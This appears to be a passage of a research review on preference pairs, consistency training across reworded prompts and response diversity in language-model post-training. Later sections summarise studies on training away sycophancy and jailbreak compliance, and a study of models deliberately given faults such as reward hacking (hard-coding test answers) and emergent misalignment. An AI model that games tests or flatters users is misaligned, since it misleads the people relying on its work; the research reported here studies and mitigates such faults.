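| CLAIR | +0.55 (−1.68) | +7.65 (+2.93) | −1.05 (−5.22) |
| On-policy | +4.00 (+0.56) | +4.65 (+0.02) | +3.65 (+1.60) |
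| Off-policy | +1.10 (−0.74) | +0.80 (−1.99) | +2.70 (+0.64) |
| Stronger preferred | −5.00 (−6.94) | −1.70 (−2.72) | −6.50 (−12.51) |

GPT-4-turbo wrote or revised the preferred responses in both the first row and the last row, which is the control, but training on the control's pairs made Llama worse with all three losses. On a later version of the benchmark, SFT on the control's preferred responses alone raised the score by up to 5.05 points, compared with 2.70 for SFT on the CLAIR revisions. So the damage came from comparing GPT-4-turbo's answers with Llama's, presumably because the two differ in many ways that don't matter.

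The advantage of CLAIR over on-policy pairs is much less certain. With DPO, the on-policy pairs did better in the table. On the later version of MixEval-Hard, the best CLAIR run gained 5.95 points and the best on-policy run gained 5.35. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, an on-policy run gained 7.63 points and CLAIR with APO-zero gained 5.08. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also chose the best checkpoints by their MixEval-Hard scores, which inflates all the maximums on that benchmark. Taking both responses from one model may remove most of the harmful differences, and making the responses even more alike may add only a small gain, if any.

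### Similar text with a real difference in quality

The 2025 paper *DCRM* combines its two measures of difference with a measure of quality. Its authors, Huang and Goyal, score each pair by its distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\mathrm{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the preferred response's reward model score minus the dispreferred response's, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits between them, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log probabilities under the reference model. The numerator represents useful differences and the denominator represents all differences. Identical responses score zero because neither is better.

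The denominator is 3 for the two sentences about the number, which are one edit apart and have log probabilities of −12 and −11 in the earlier example. For an average pair of Llama 2's own responses it is about 460, so with the same reward margin the near-duplicate pair would score about 150 times higher.

Huang and Goyal trained three small models with DPO on 60,000 prompts and compared three types of dataset. Both responses could come from one model, with a reward model choosing the best and worst of five. They could come from two models, again with a reward model choosing. Or they could come from two models, with the stronger model's response always preferred. The results for Llama 3.2 1B, which won 14.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons before training, were:

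| Source of the responses | Preferred response | Edits | Log probability gap | Reward margin | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Reward model's choice | 434 | 120 | 0.042 | 22.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reward model's choice | 370 | 85 | 0.017 | 24.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Reward model's choice | 526 | 176 | 0.021 | 19.4% |
| Gemma and Mistral | Reward model's choice | 542 | 228 | 0.020 | 20.0% |
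| Gemma and Mistral | Always Gemma's | 542 | 228 | 0.010 | 10.3% |

The last two rows use the same pairs of responses and differ only in that about 30% of the labels are reversed, which turns a clear improvement into a loss. Huang and Goyal found consistent differences in style between Gemma's and Mistral's responses, such as more emojis in Gemma's, and the trained model picked up these differences. If Gemma's response is always the preferred one, emojis predict the label perfectly on any pair where only Gemma used them, but they predict it less well if the reward model sometimes scores Mistral's higher.

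Across the trained models, a dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The log probability gap alone correlated nearly as strongly (−0.55), followed by edit distance (−0.51) and the reward margin (0.43). The datasets also differ in other ways, so these correlations don't show that closeness itself caused the gains.

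A better test is to choose different pairs from the same responses. $N$ responses per prompt give $N^2$ ways to choose a preferred and a dispreferred one, and best-of-$N^2$ pairing takes the pair with the highest DCRM. For Llama 3.2's own responses, this cut the average edit distance from 434 to 356 and the reward margin from 0.042 to 0.036, and the win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8%. For Llama 2 7B, the win rate barely changed, from 22.36% to 22.41%, perhaps because that model's responses were already similar.

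Without the reward margin, the formula picks the closest pairs whether or not one response is better. Training on these pairs raised Llama 2's win rate from 12.6% to only 14.8%, compared with 22.4% for the full formula, so about three quarters of the gain was lost. Removing edit distance while keeping the reward margin raised the win rate to 24.0%, although the score on another benchmark fell.

Revising a response doesn't guarantee a real difference in quality. In *PopAlign* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024), a model revised its own answers to improve them, and GPT-4 preferred the revised version only 55.5% of the time. GPT-4 preferred a large model's answer to a small model's 88% of the time. CLAIR avoids this problem by having a stronger model write the revisions, but a method that relies on a model's own answers can't do that.

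### How much the preferred response matters

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the preferred response matters more than the contrast between the two responses. They took five responses per prompt, ranked them with a reward model and trained the open model Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different pairs. When the worst response was always the dispreferred one, changing the preferred response from second-worst to best raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always the preferred one, changing the dispreferred response from worst to second-best lowered the win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%.

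They then kept the preferred responses identical and changed only the gap. Widening the gap added 0.8 points in one comparison and 1.4 in another. Improving the preferred responses while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 and 8.7 points. But even their narrow gaps were at least 1.3 points on the reward model's scale, so they did not test pairs without a real difference in quality. By their formula, DPO would have nothing to learn if $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ were the same.

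Geng and colleagues also started from Tülu but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with worse ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter version. The larger Qwen model averaged 57.5 on 11 benchmarks, about the same as Tülu's 57.2. DPO on these pairs raised Tülu's average to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with a dataset whose preferred responses came from much stronger models.

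Geng and colleagues also built 21 datasets, one for each pair of model sizes in the Qwen family, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Tülu's performance after training rose with the average rating difference between preferred and dispreferred responses up to about 0.55, then levelled off. Improving the preferred responses helped little once they were as good as Tülu's own. Two datasets made Tülu worse. Both used preferred responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and dispreferred responses from one of the next two sizes down. In both cases, training lowered the probability of the preferred responses as well as the dispreferred ones. The researchers suspect that DPO was lowering the probability of responses much better than any Tülu could write.

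The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that widening the gap eventually stops helping much. Pan and colleagues' narrow gaps may already have been past that point, but the studies' rating scales are too different to check. The studies also emphasise different tests. In one of Pan and colleagues' comparisons, improving the preferred responses added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval but only 0.7 on school arithmetic. Geng and colleagues' average is weighted mostly towards tests of knowledge and reasoning, where a polished style matters less.

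For reasoning problems, even the correctness of the final answer may matter less than expected. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four sets of preference pairs from the same 3,500 mathematics problems, one for each combination of correct and incorrect answers. All four sets raised the model's score, from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring correct answers to incorrect ones helped most, but even the reverse helped. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the answer. Most of the gain could also have come from something all four runs shared, such as practice on this kind of text. Either explanation is a reason for caution about consistency methods that grade only the final answer.

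### Choosing the dispreferred response

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that failures from smaller models worked better as dispreferred responses than the student model's own near misses, even though those are the mistakes it actually makes. They trained Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming problems, always pairing the same correct GPT-4o solutions with programs that failed at least one test. The result held at every size. As they replaced a 14-billion-parameter student's own failures with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the student's success rate rose from 59.7% to 63.3%.

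One of their examples is a program that should return the largest number in a list. A version that returns the smallest number gets the central idea wrong. A version that returns the largest number, or zero if that is greater, fails only when every number is negative. Because this second version is mostly right, lowering its probability also discourages much of what the student should learn.

They tested this by sampling eight failures per problem from one model and choosing those that were more or less probable under the student's reference model. The chosen programs had to pass the same share of tests and be within 32 tokens of each other. For one source, the less probable failures led to a success rate of 63.1% and the more probable ones to 61.9%. The difference is small, but correctness and length can't explain it, so this is the best-controlled comparison of dispreferred responses here.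 It doesn't directly test near-duplicates, since a program can be probable without resembling the preferred one.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, try to settle the dispute between strong contrast and fine distinctions by deriving the ideal source of dispreferred responses. If the preferred responses come from the reference model and the trainer wants to reach a target model $\pi^*$, that source is

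$$\pi_l(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Substituting this into Pan and colleagues' formula, with $\pi_w=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, gives exactly $\pi^*$. Suppose the reference model answers "months" 60% of the time and the target is 90%. The ideal source of dispreferred responses answers "months" 20% of the time with a beta of 1, and 56% of the time with a beta of 0.1. In the second case, more than half of the dispreferred responses would be correct. The small difference between 60% and 56% is enough to reach the 90% target because DPO amplifies it strongly.

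The formula covers how often each answer appears on each side of the dataset, but not how similar the two responses in a pair are, so it doesn't determine whether to pair "months" with a near-duplicate or with something quite different. It also requires the trainer to know the target probabilities, which usually means already knowing the answer to the problem training is supposed to solve.

### Why the evidence conflicts

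Much of the disagreement comes from using "similar" to mean overlap in text, closeness in the model's internal representation, or no real difference in quality. Two responses can be similar in one of these senses but not another. "The number refers to months" and "The number refers to friends" have nearly the same text but differ greatly in quality. Two refusals can share few words yet be equally good and close in representation.

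| Study | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | Text overlap, along with the source of the responses |
| *DCRM* | Text distance, probability gap and reward margin |
| Pan and colleagues | Quality of each response |
| Geng and colleagues | Difference in quality, through the sizes of the two models |
| Lee and colleagues | Correctness and quality of reasoning |
| Cai and colleagues | Source of the dispreferred response and its probability under the reference model |
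| Razin and colleagues | Closeness in internal representation, through the CHES score |

The evidence for similar pairs mostly concerns similarity in text, while the evidence against them mostly concerns similarity in representation and quality. In the refusal experiment, most pairs had two responses of the same type that differed little in quality. In other tests by the same researchers, edit distance did not predict displacement. CLAIR's pairs overlapped in text, but a stronger model had improved one response in each pair. The two results are therefore compatible, and both favour pairs that differ clearly in quality and little in other ways.

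Pairs that are close in both text and representation but differ in quality, like "months" and "friends", remain the hard case. CLAIR gained far more with APO-zero than with DPO in the main test, which suggests that such pairs are more useful when the loss also keeps up the probability of the preferred response. But D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not measure how close their pairs were in representation. There is also no direct comparison with imitation. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) uses SFT on small corrections at the point where a model's reasoning goes wrong, and leaves for future work a version of DPO that would also lower the probability of the original mistake.

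None of these studies measured how varied the trained models' responses were to the same prompt or to reworded versions of it. They report accuracy and win rates, which can rise even if a model gives the same answer every time. Won and colleagues come closest, estimating that the preferences in two instruction datasets are more spread out than the reference model's responses, and arguing that DPO therefore spreads the model's probability more widely. But their estimate describes the change that training makes, not the range of answers the trained model gives.

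Pairs whose responses don't differ in quality are probably the greatest danger to diversity. If "The number refers to months" is preferred to "It means two months", the label is arbitrary, and DPO trains the model to avoid a correct answer. Preferring it to "The number refers to friends" doesn't train the model to abandon a phrasing, because the two responses differ only in the word that makes one of them wrong.

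## Comparisons of methods that train agreement across reworded prompts

Several methods train a model to answer reworded prompts consistently without using preference pairs, so they can't mistakenly mark a good answer as dispreferred. The simplest is SFT on many wordings of a request with the same reference answer for each, which Zhao and colleagues used as their first stage. Two methods from February 2024 add a term to the SFT loss. One compares the model's output probabilities under different wordings, and the other compares its internal representations.

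### Matching output probabilities

Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, developed their method (PPCL) for voice assistants. When a user says "wake me up at five am this week", the assistant has to identify the intent, setting an alarm, and the details, such as the time. Users phrase such requests differently and speech recognition adds errors, so the researchers altered requests with sound-alike words, synonyms and paraphrases. The model then trains on the original and the altered request together:

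$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{altered}}+\lambda_3\,\mathrm{JS}(p,q),\qquad \mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

The first two terms are SFT losses with the same correct output. The third is the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between $p$ and $q$, the model's output distributions for the two requests, and $m$ is their average. It is zero when the distributions are identical and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. If a model answers "months" 90% of the time under one wording and 10% under the other, with "friends" as the only alternative, the divergence is 0.37. It is zero if the model splits 50/50 under both wordings, and also if it always answers "months" under both.

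The SFT terms therefore narrow the range of answers, while the JS term doesn't do so by itself. The JS term is zero when the model fits the reference answer perfectly under both wordings, so it doesn't change what a perfect fit is. It can still affect the course of training and how the model behaves on new prompts.

The JS term is also weak for near-duplicates because it is averaged over all the tokens in the response. If "months" or "friends" is the only uncertain token out of five, a value of 0.37 at that token averages to 0.07. In a 200-token response, the average would be about 0.002.

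Ordinary fine-tuned models were less accurate on altered requests. PPCL recovered an average of 59% of the lost accuracy in identifying intents and 69% in extracting details. It also outperformed adding altered requests to the training data, while using a tenth as many.

### Pulling representations together

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, work with the model's hidden embeddings instead. Their method, CoIN, matches each training example with a positive, which has a paraphrased instruction but the same input and output. It contrasts the example with negatives, which have the same instruction but a different input and output. The researchers didn't take negatives from other tasks because models already represent different tasks very differently, so such contrasts would teach them little. The contrastive loss is:

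$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}}=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h_j^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $h$, $h^+$ and $h_j^-$ are the hidden embeddings of the example, its positive and its negatives, taken at the last token. Sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. $\tau$ is 0.05, so small differences in similarity change the loss a lot. With one negative, the loss is 0.69 if the positive and the negative are equally similar to the example. It falls to 0.13 if their similarities are 0.9 and 0.8, and rises to 2.13 if those values are swapped. CoIN adds this loss to the SFT loss with a limited weight, because too large a weight harmed the model's ability to generate text.

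Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca, an open model from 2023, on 52,000 examples and a paraphrase of each. They tested it on familiar tasks with new instructions, some of which had typos, substituted words or random characters at the end. Average accuracy was 2.5 points higher than with SFT on the same data, and it varied less between instructions. Alpaca is now out of date, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

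### A controlled comparison

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, compared these approaches on four base models. Sadrieh trained the models on 48 datasets, each with several human-written prompt wordings, and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task.

Sadrieh also measured how much of the sensitivity to wording depends on the example. Suppose a test has two questions and two wordings. If wording A works for both questions and wording B for neither, a user can choose A. If A works only for the first question and B only for the second, both score 50% and neither is better overall. Sadrieh separated these cases by comparing two gaps. The local gap is the difference between the best and worst wordings' scores on each example, averaged over all examples. The global gap is the difference between the best and worst wordings'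 average scores on the whole dataset. One minus the ratio of the global gap to the local gap gives the share of sensitivity due to the interaction of wording and example, which is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

This share averaged 54%. It was above 70% on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, but only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few wordings did badly on almost everything. The average fits the finding by Faghih and colleagues that rewording helps on some questions and hurts on others. The share probably depends somewhat on the number of wordings, since each extra one adds a chance of an unusually good or bad result. ANLI had 15 wordings and HellaSwag had five. But another dataset with 15 had a share of only about 34%, so the number of wordings can't fully explain the differences.

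The table gives each model's average ROUGE-L on the unfamiliar tasks, multiplied by 100, with the variance across wordings in parentheses. Sadrieh calculated this variance for each example and averaged it over the examples the model solved under at least one wording. The variance of a score that is either 0 or 1 can't exceed 0.25.

| Training | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B |
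|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording (average of three runs) | 48.2 (0.128) | 63.4 (0.036) | 51.7 (0.136) | 53.6 (0.032) |
| Many wordings, shuffled | 52.2 (0.114) | 65.8 (0.031) | 54.8 (0.124) | 59.9 (0.033) |
| PPCL | 52.1 (0.124) | 65.5 (0.022) | 51.1 (0.143) | 56.9 (0.036) |
| CoIN | 51.0 (0.119) | 64.3 (0.035) | 54.5 (0.130) | 59.4 (0.030) |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 (0.067) | 64.3 (0.026) | 54.1 (0.056) | 55.0 (0.034) |

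Training on many wordings shuffled together, with no extra loss term, gave the highest score in the table for every model. Some of its lead over a single wording may come from longer training, because every extra wording added training steps. PPCL had the lowest variance on Llama 3.1 8B but the highest on both Qwen models.

Prompt-TIES, one of two methods that Sadrieh developed, changes how training combines the gradients from different wordings of an example. Ordinary training averages them, even where they conflict. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite signs on 57% of the parameters. Prompt-TIES drops the smallest 20% of each gradient's entries, finds the sign with the larger total magnitude for each parameter, and averages only the entries with that sign.

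This roughly halved the variance in the two small models but not in the larger ones, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters. The reduction nearly disappears under a different score, which checks only whether the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. By that score, the variance was 0.151 with Prompt-TIES and 0.165 with shuffled wordings in Llama 3.2 1B, and 0.063 and 0.064 in Qwen3 0.6B. Much of the improvement may therefore be in how the model writes its answer rather than in which answer it assigns the highest probability. The variance can also fall because the model gets worse, since an example that it sometimes solved before training drops out of the average if it never solves it afterwards.

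### Why the extra terms helped so little

CoIN takes its hidden embedding at the last token of the answer, after the model has processed the correct answer. A positive ends in the same answer as the original example and a negative ends in a different one, so the model can lower the loss just by encoding the answer. Sadrieh's measurements fit this explanation and show that CoIN aligned the labels rather than the prompts. Sadrieh measured how much more similar two wordings of one example were than different examples. In Llama 3.2 1B, this difference at the end of the answer was 0.78 with CoIN and 0.02 with shuffled wordings. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to start answering, it was 0.21 with CoIN and 0.24 with shuffled wordings.

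Sadrieh then applied the contrastive loss at the end of the prompt in the two small models. This raised the difference there to 0.61 in both, but ROUGE-L fell by 0.4 points in one and 4.4 in the other, and the variance did not improve. So bringing equivalent prompts closer together inside the models did not make their answers more robust. This is evidence against the idea behind CoIN as well as its choice of token.

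PPCL reduced the divergence between wordings only on familiar tasks, judging by the closest comparison, a run with the same kind of batches but no JS term. On new examples of the training tasks, the JS term lowered the divergence from 0.026 to 0.024 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.025 to 0.021 in Llama 3.1 8B. On unfamiliar tasks, the divergence was higher with the term, at 0.088 against 0.081 in the 1B model and 0.062 against 0.058 in the 8B model. More tuning might help both PPCL and CoIN, since Sadrieh set the weight of the JS term on one model and used CoIN's published settings.

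### Learning from a majority vote

All of these methods need a correct answer for every training prompt. Flip-Flop Consistency (F2C), which Hejabi and colleagues presented at the 2026 ACL conference, uses a majority vote instead. The model picks its most probable label under each wording. If more than half of the wordings lead to the same label, that label becomes the target for all of them. Otherwise, training skips the example.

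The loss has two terms. The SFT term raises the probability of the majority label under every wording. The alignment term averages the model's output distributions for the wordings where it is most confident in that label, then pulls the distributions for the other wordings towards this average. The researchers compared F2C with the vote alone and with swarm distillation, an older method that pulls the outputs for all wordings towards each other, whether or not they are correct. The table shows the average change for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 11 classification datasets, in percentage points.

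| Method | Agreement | F1 | Spread of F1 across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.38 | +1.40 | −0.47 |
| Majority vote alone | +11.68 | +8.36 | −3.05 |
| F2C | +11.62 | +8.94 | −3.29 |

The vote accounts for all of the gain in agreement, and the alignment term adds about half a point of F1. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, F2C raised agreement by 14.21 points and F1 by 7.98.

The gains also carried over to other tasks. When Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen on one dataset and tested it on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 pairings and F1 rose in 74. This is more encouraging than Sadrieh's result for PPCL. However, F2C started from a model that already followed instructions, and Hejabi and colleagues did not train on three datasets where F2C had worked poorly.

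If six of ten wordings of a prompt lead to the same answer, F2C trains the model to give that answer under all ten, whether or not it is right. On a test of word senses, F2C raised Llama's agreement across wordings from 59% to 65%, but Llama's F1 fell from 35 to 30. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, agreement reached 99% with an F1 of only 67.

F2C works only on classification, but a trainer could adapt it to open questions by sampling one answer for each of ten wordings. The effect on diversity would depend on how evenly the answers were split. With five equally likely story ideas, one would get a strict majority only about 3% of the time, so training would usually skip the prompt. An idea with a probability of 60% would get a strict majority about 63% of the time, and the loss would then raise its probability towards 100% under every wording.

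### Copying from a clean prompt

A trainer can also use the model's behavior on one prompt as the target for its behavior on the others, instead of counting votes. Irpan, Turner and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, tested two such methods in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers a clean prompt such as "What is 2+2?". The trainer then adds a misleading remark to the prompt, for example that a maths expert usually answers 5, and trains the model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to give its original answer. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model to match its internal activations instead of its answer, by penalizing the squared distance between the activations for the two prompts.

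BCT and ACT both made models less sycophantic, meaning less likely to go along with a user's mistaken belief. On one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, BCT also cut the share of harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash fulfilled from 67.8% to 2.9%. ACT was less effective against jailbreaks but rarely made models refuse harmless requests.

Training a model to ignore misleading hints can also make it ignore useful ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with BCT, ACT and two related methods. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. In training, the hint came before the answer options, and the effect was usually much smaller when it came after them. The models had learned to ignore a kind of hint in a particular place without judging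 whether it was right.

Training a model to copy answers and training it to copy internal states can also have opposite effects. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B in conversations where the user rejected every answer, which tends to make the model's replies sound distressed. BCT nearly eliminated such replies, while ACT and two other methods that match internal states made them more frequent.

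### What agreement makes permanent

BCT and ACT assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. In a paper for ICML 2026, Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute tested what happens when it doesn't. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 models, each with one of four faults: sycophancy, reliance on spurious correlations, reward hacking or emergent misalignment. Reward hacking means exploiting loopholes in a task, such as hard-coding the answers to a program's tests. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after narrow training, for example on risky financial advice.

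The researchers then applied seven consistency methods. In five, the model produced its own training answers, for example by sampling three and keeping the most probable, or by revising a draft. The other two were BCT and ACT. The last two columns show the average change in how often the fault occurred, in percentage points.

| Fault | Runs in which it decreased, all methods | Change with BCT | Change with ACT |
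|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani's results for sycophancy seem to contradict those of Irpan and colleagues, but the two studies started with different models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, which usually answer clean prompts without flattery. Africa and Mani used models that were already sycophantic, so the answers those models copied were often sycophantic too.

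Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes unstable behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model produced training answers for the same prompts, their answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This result supports the explanation only indirectly, because it compares two models rather than one model under different wordings. If the explanation is right, the behaviours that vary least are the most likely to become permanent, whether or not they are good.

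Training on the model's own unselected outputs still lowered reward hacking by 7.1 points, but it lowered sycophancy by only 0.7. Sycophancy rose by 7.8 points when models trained on their own revised drafts, so choosing or revising answers seems to have made sycophancy worse. Consistency training also raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models but barely changed it in the instruction-tuned versions.

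### Agreement and accuracy, but not diversity

The main results of these studies report agreement, accuracy or how often a fault occurs, not the diversity of responses to a single prompt.

| Study | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Qiang and colleagues | Accuracy and F1 |
| Yan and colleagues | Accuracy and its spread across wordings |
| Sadrieh | ROUGE-L, variance across wordings, divergence between output distributions |
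| Hejabi and colleagues | Agreement, F1 and its spread across wordings |
| Irpan and colleagues | Sycophancy, harmful compliance, refusals and accuracy |
| Africa and Mani | Frequency of each fault, general benchmarks |

Sadrieh's answers could not show this kind of diversity because the models always chose the most probable token, so the same prompt would have produced the same answer again. The JS divergence can't show it either, because it measures only the difference between wordings.

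Hejabi and colleagues came closest by checking whether F2C had made the model treat all questions alike. On a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, the average distance between internal representations of examples with different correct labels rose slightly, from 0.028 to 0.032. This is evidence against the constant-answer failure that Sadanandan and Behzadan saw, but it doesn't show how many different answers the model would give to one question. F2C already computes the probability of every label under every wording, so the researchers could have calculated the collision probability within each wording.

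## Measurements of diversity before and after preference training

The consistency studies did not measure diversity among responses to the same prompt, but other researchers have measured it during ordinary post-training. This process turns a base model (one trained only to predict text) into an assistant through stages such as SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The researchers compare responses from checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each stage. Their results depend a good deal on how they measure diversity.

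### Four measures of variety

In their study of the Olmo 3 models, Karouzos and colleagues use four measures of diversity among answers to a single prompt.

The simplest counts distinct n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) divides the count by the number to expect from random draws:

$$\mathrm{EAD}_n=\frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(1-\frac1V\right)^{T}\right)}$$

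Here $U$ is the number of different n-grams across all the answers, $T$ is the total number of n-grams, and $V$ is the size of the model's vocabulary. If $V$ is 100,000, the denominator is 995 when $T$ is 1,000 and 13,929 when $T$ is 15,000, so it stays close to $T$ and the adjustment is small. EAD measures variety in wording, not in meaning.

Embedding distance measures how much answers differ in meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and the score is one minus the cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs of answers. It is near 0 when the answers are all alike and near 1 when they have little in common. However, it may miss differences in meaning between near-duplicates. For example, "The number refers to months" and "The number refers to friends" share a topic and nearly all their words, so their vectors are probably close.

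Contradiction scores should handle that case better. For each pair of answers, a classifier estimates the probability that one implies the other and the probability that one contradicts the other. The score is one minus the average difference between the two probabilities. It is 0 if all the answers imply each other, 1 if they are logically unrelated, and 2 if they all contradict each other. "Months" and "friends" should score near 2. For longer answers, Karouzos and colleagues compare sentences by position, first with first and so on, so an extra opening sentence in one of two otherwise identical answers could cause the wrong sentences to be compared.

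The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different answers. For $K$ answers, one makes a $K\times K$ table of cosine similarities, divides it by $K$, finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and calculates

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 if all the answers are identical, $K$ if they are all unrelated, and 2 if they form two equal groups of identical answers, with the groups unrelated to each other. Other values are harder to interpret. For example, sixteen answers score 1.26 if fifteen are identical and one is unrelated, but also if every pair is only 0.035 apart in embedding distance. Karouzos and colleagues warn that agreement between their two measures is not independent confirmation, because they use the same embeddings for both.

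### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 suits this kind of study because its developers released a checkpoint after every stage, along with the training data. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summarizing, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and removed any written reasoning before measuring the rest.

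The checkpoints belong to three lines of training. The Think models learned to reason from about 2.3 million worked examples generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly and learned from a broader mix of sources. Both lines went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows each change in average embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's average.

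| Line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

In both lines, the average number of effectively different answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. By these averages, the Think line kept slightly more diversity than Instruct, although the abstract describes Think as collapsing more overall.

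The −38% for Instruct is misleading because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model. That Think model retained 38% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's SFT used broader data and raised this to 62%, but DPO then lowered it to 39%, removing nearly all the diversity that Instruct's SFT had restored.

DPO removed about a tenth of the diversity that the Think models still had, but more than a third of what the Instruct models had. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removed little from the Think models because they had little diversity left. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Think models also lost a smaller proportion of what they had. The two lines of models were trained on different preference pairs, which could account for some of the gap.

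The changes varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then cut it by 37%. On a test of predicting what a program will do, DPO cut Instruct's diversity by 63%.

The sampling settings may also exaggerate the losses. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, and lower temperatures favour answers that are already likely. At 0.6, a 90/10 split between two one-token answers would become about 97/3, while a 50/50 split would stay the same. They found that the base model's embedding distance was only 11% lower at this temperature than at its recommended settings, but they did not repeat the check on the trained models, whose probabilities are presumably more lopsided.

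They also tested whether writing out reasoning causes the narrowing, by making the Think models answer without it. They report that diversity did not recover on any task and conclude that the loss lies in the model's weights, but their detailed scores include clear exceptions. On summaries of forum posts, turning off reasoning doubled the final Think model's embedding distance from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse, beating the reference summaries 13% of the time instead of 38%. Much of the regained variety may therefore have come from bad summaries.

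### Stories with more varied wording and less varied content

The measures disagreed most on story writing.

| Measure | Base | Final Think | Final Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Contradiction score | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| Vendi score | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

EAD more than tripled, while the effective number of different stories fell by more than 60%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models use varied vocabulary and phrasing to express the same content. The stories also improved, with a judge model preferring the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

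Part of the rise in EAD probably comes from less repetition within each story. EAD pools the n-grams from all 16 stories, so a base model that keeps repeating a sentence within a story scores lower even if the 16 stories have nothing in common. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) found that base models often produced repetitive text when asked for a story. The base model's EAD was also lowest on the tasks with the longest answers, where a model has most room to repeat itself. On short news summaries, EAD was 0.67 for the base model and fell to 0.59 in Think and 0.48 in Instruct. Training may therefore not have made the wording of different stories much more varied.

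The measures sometimes agree. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, with EAD, embedding distance and its own measure of how surprising each further answer is after the previous ones. All three fell during preference training.

### Which stage does the damage

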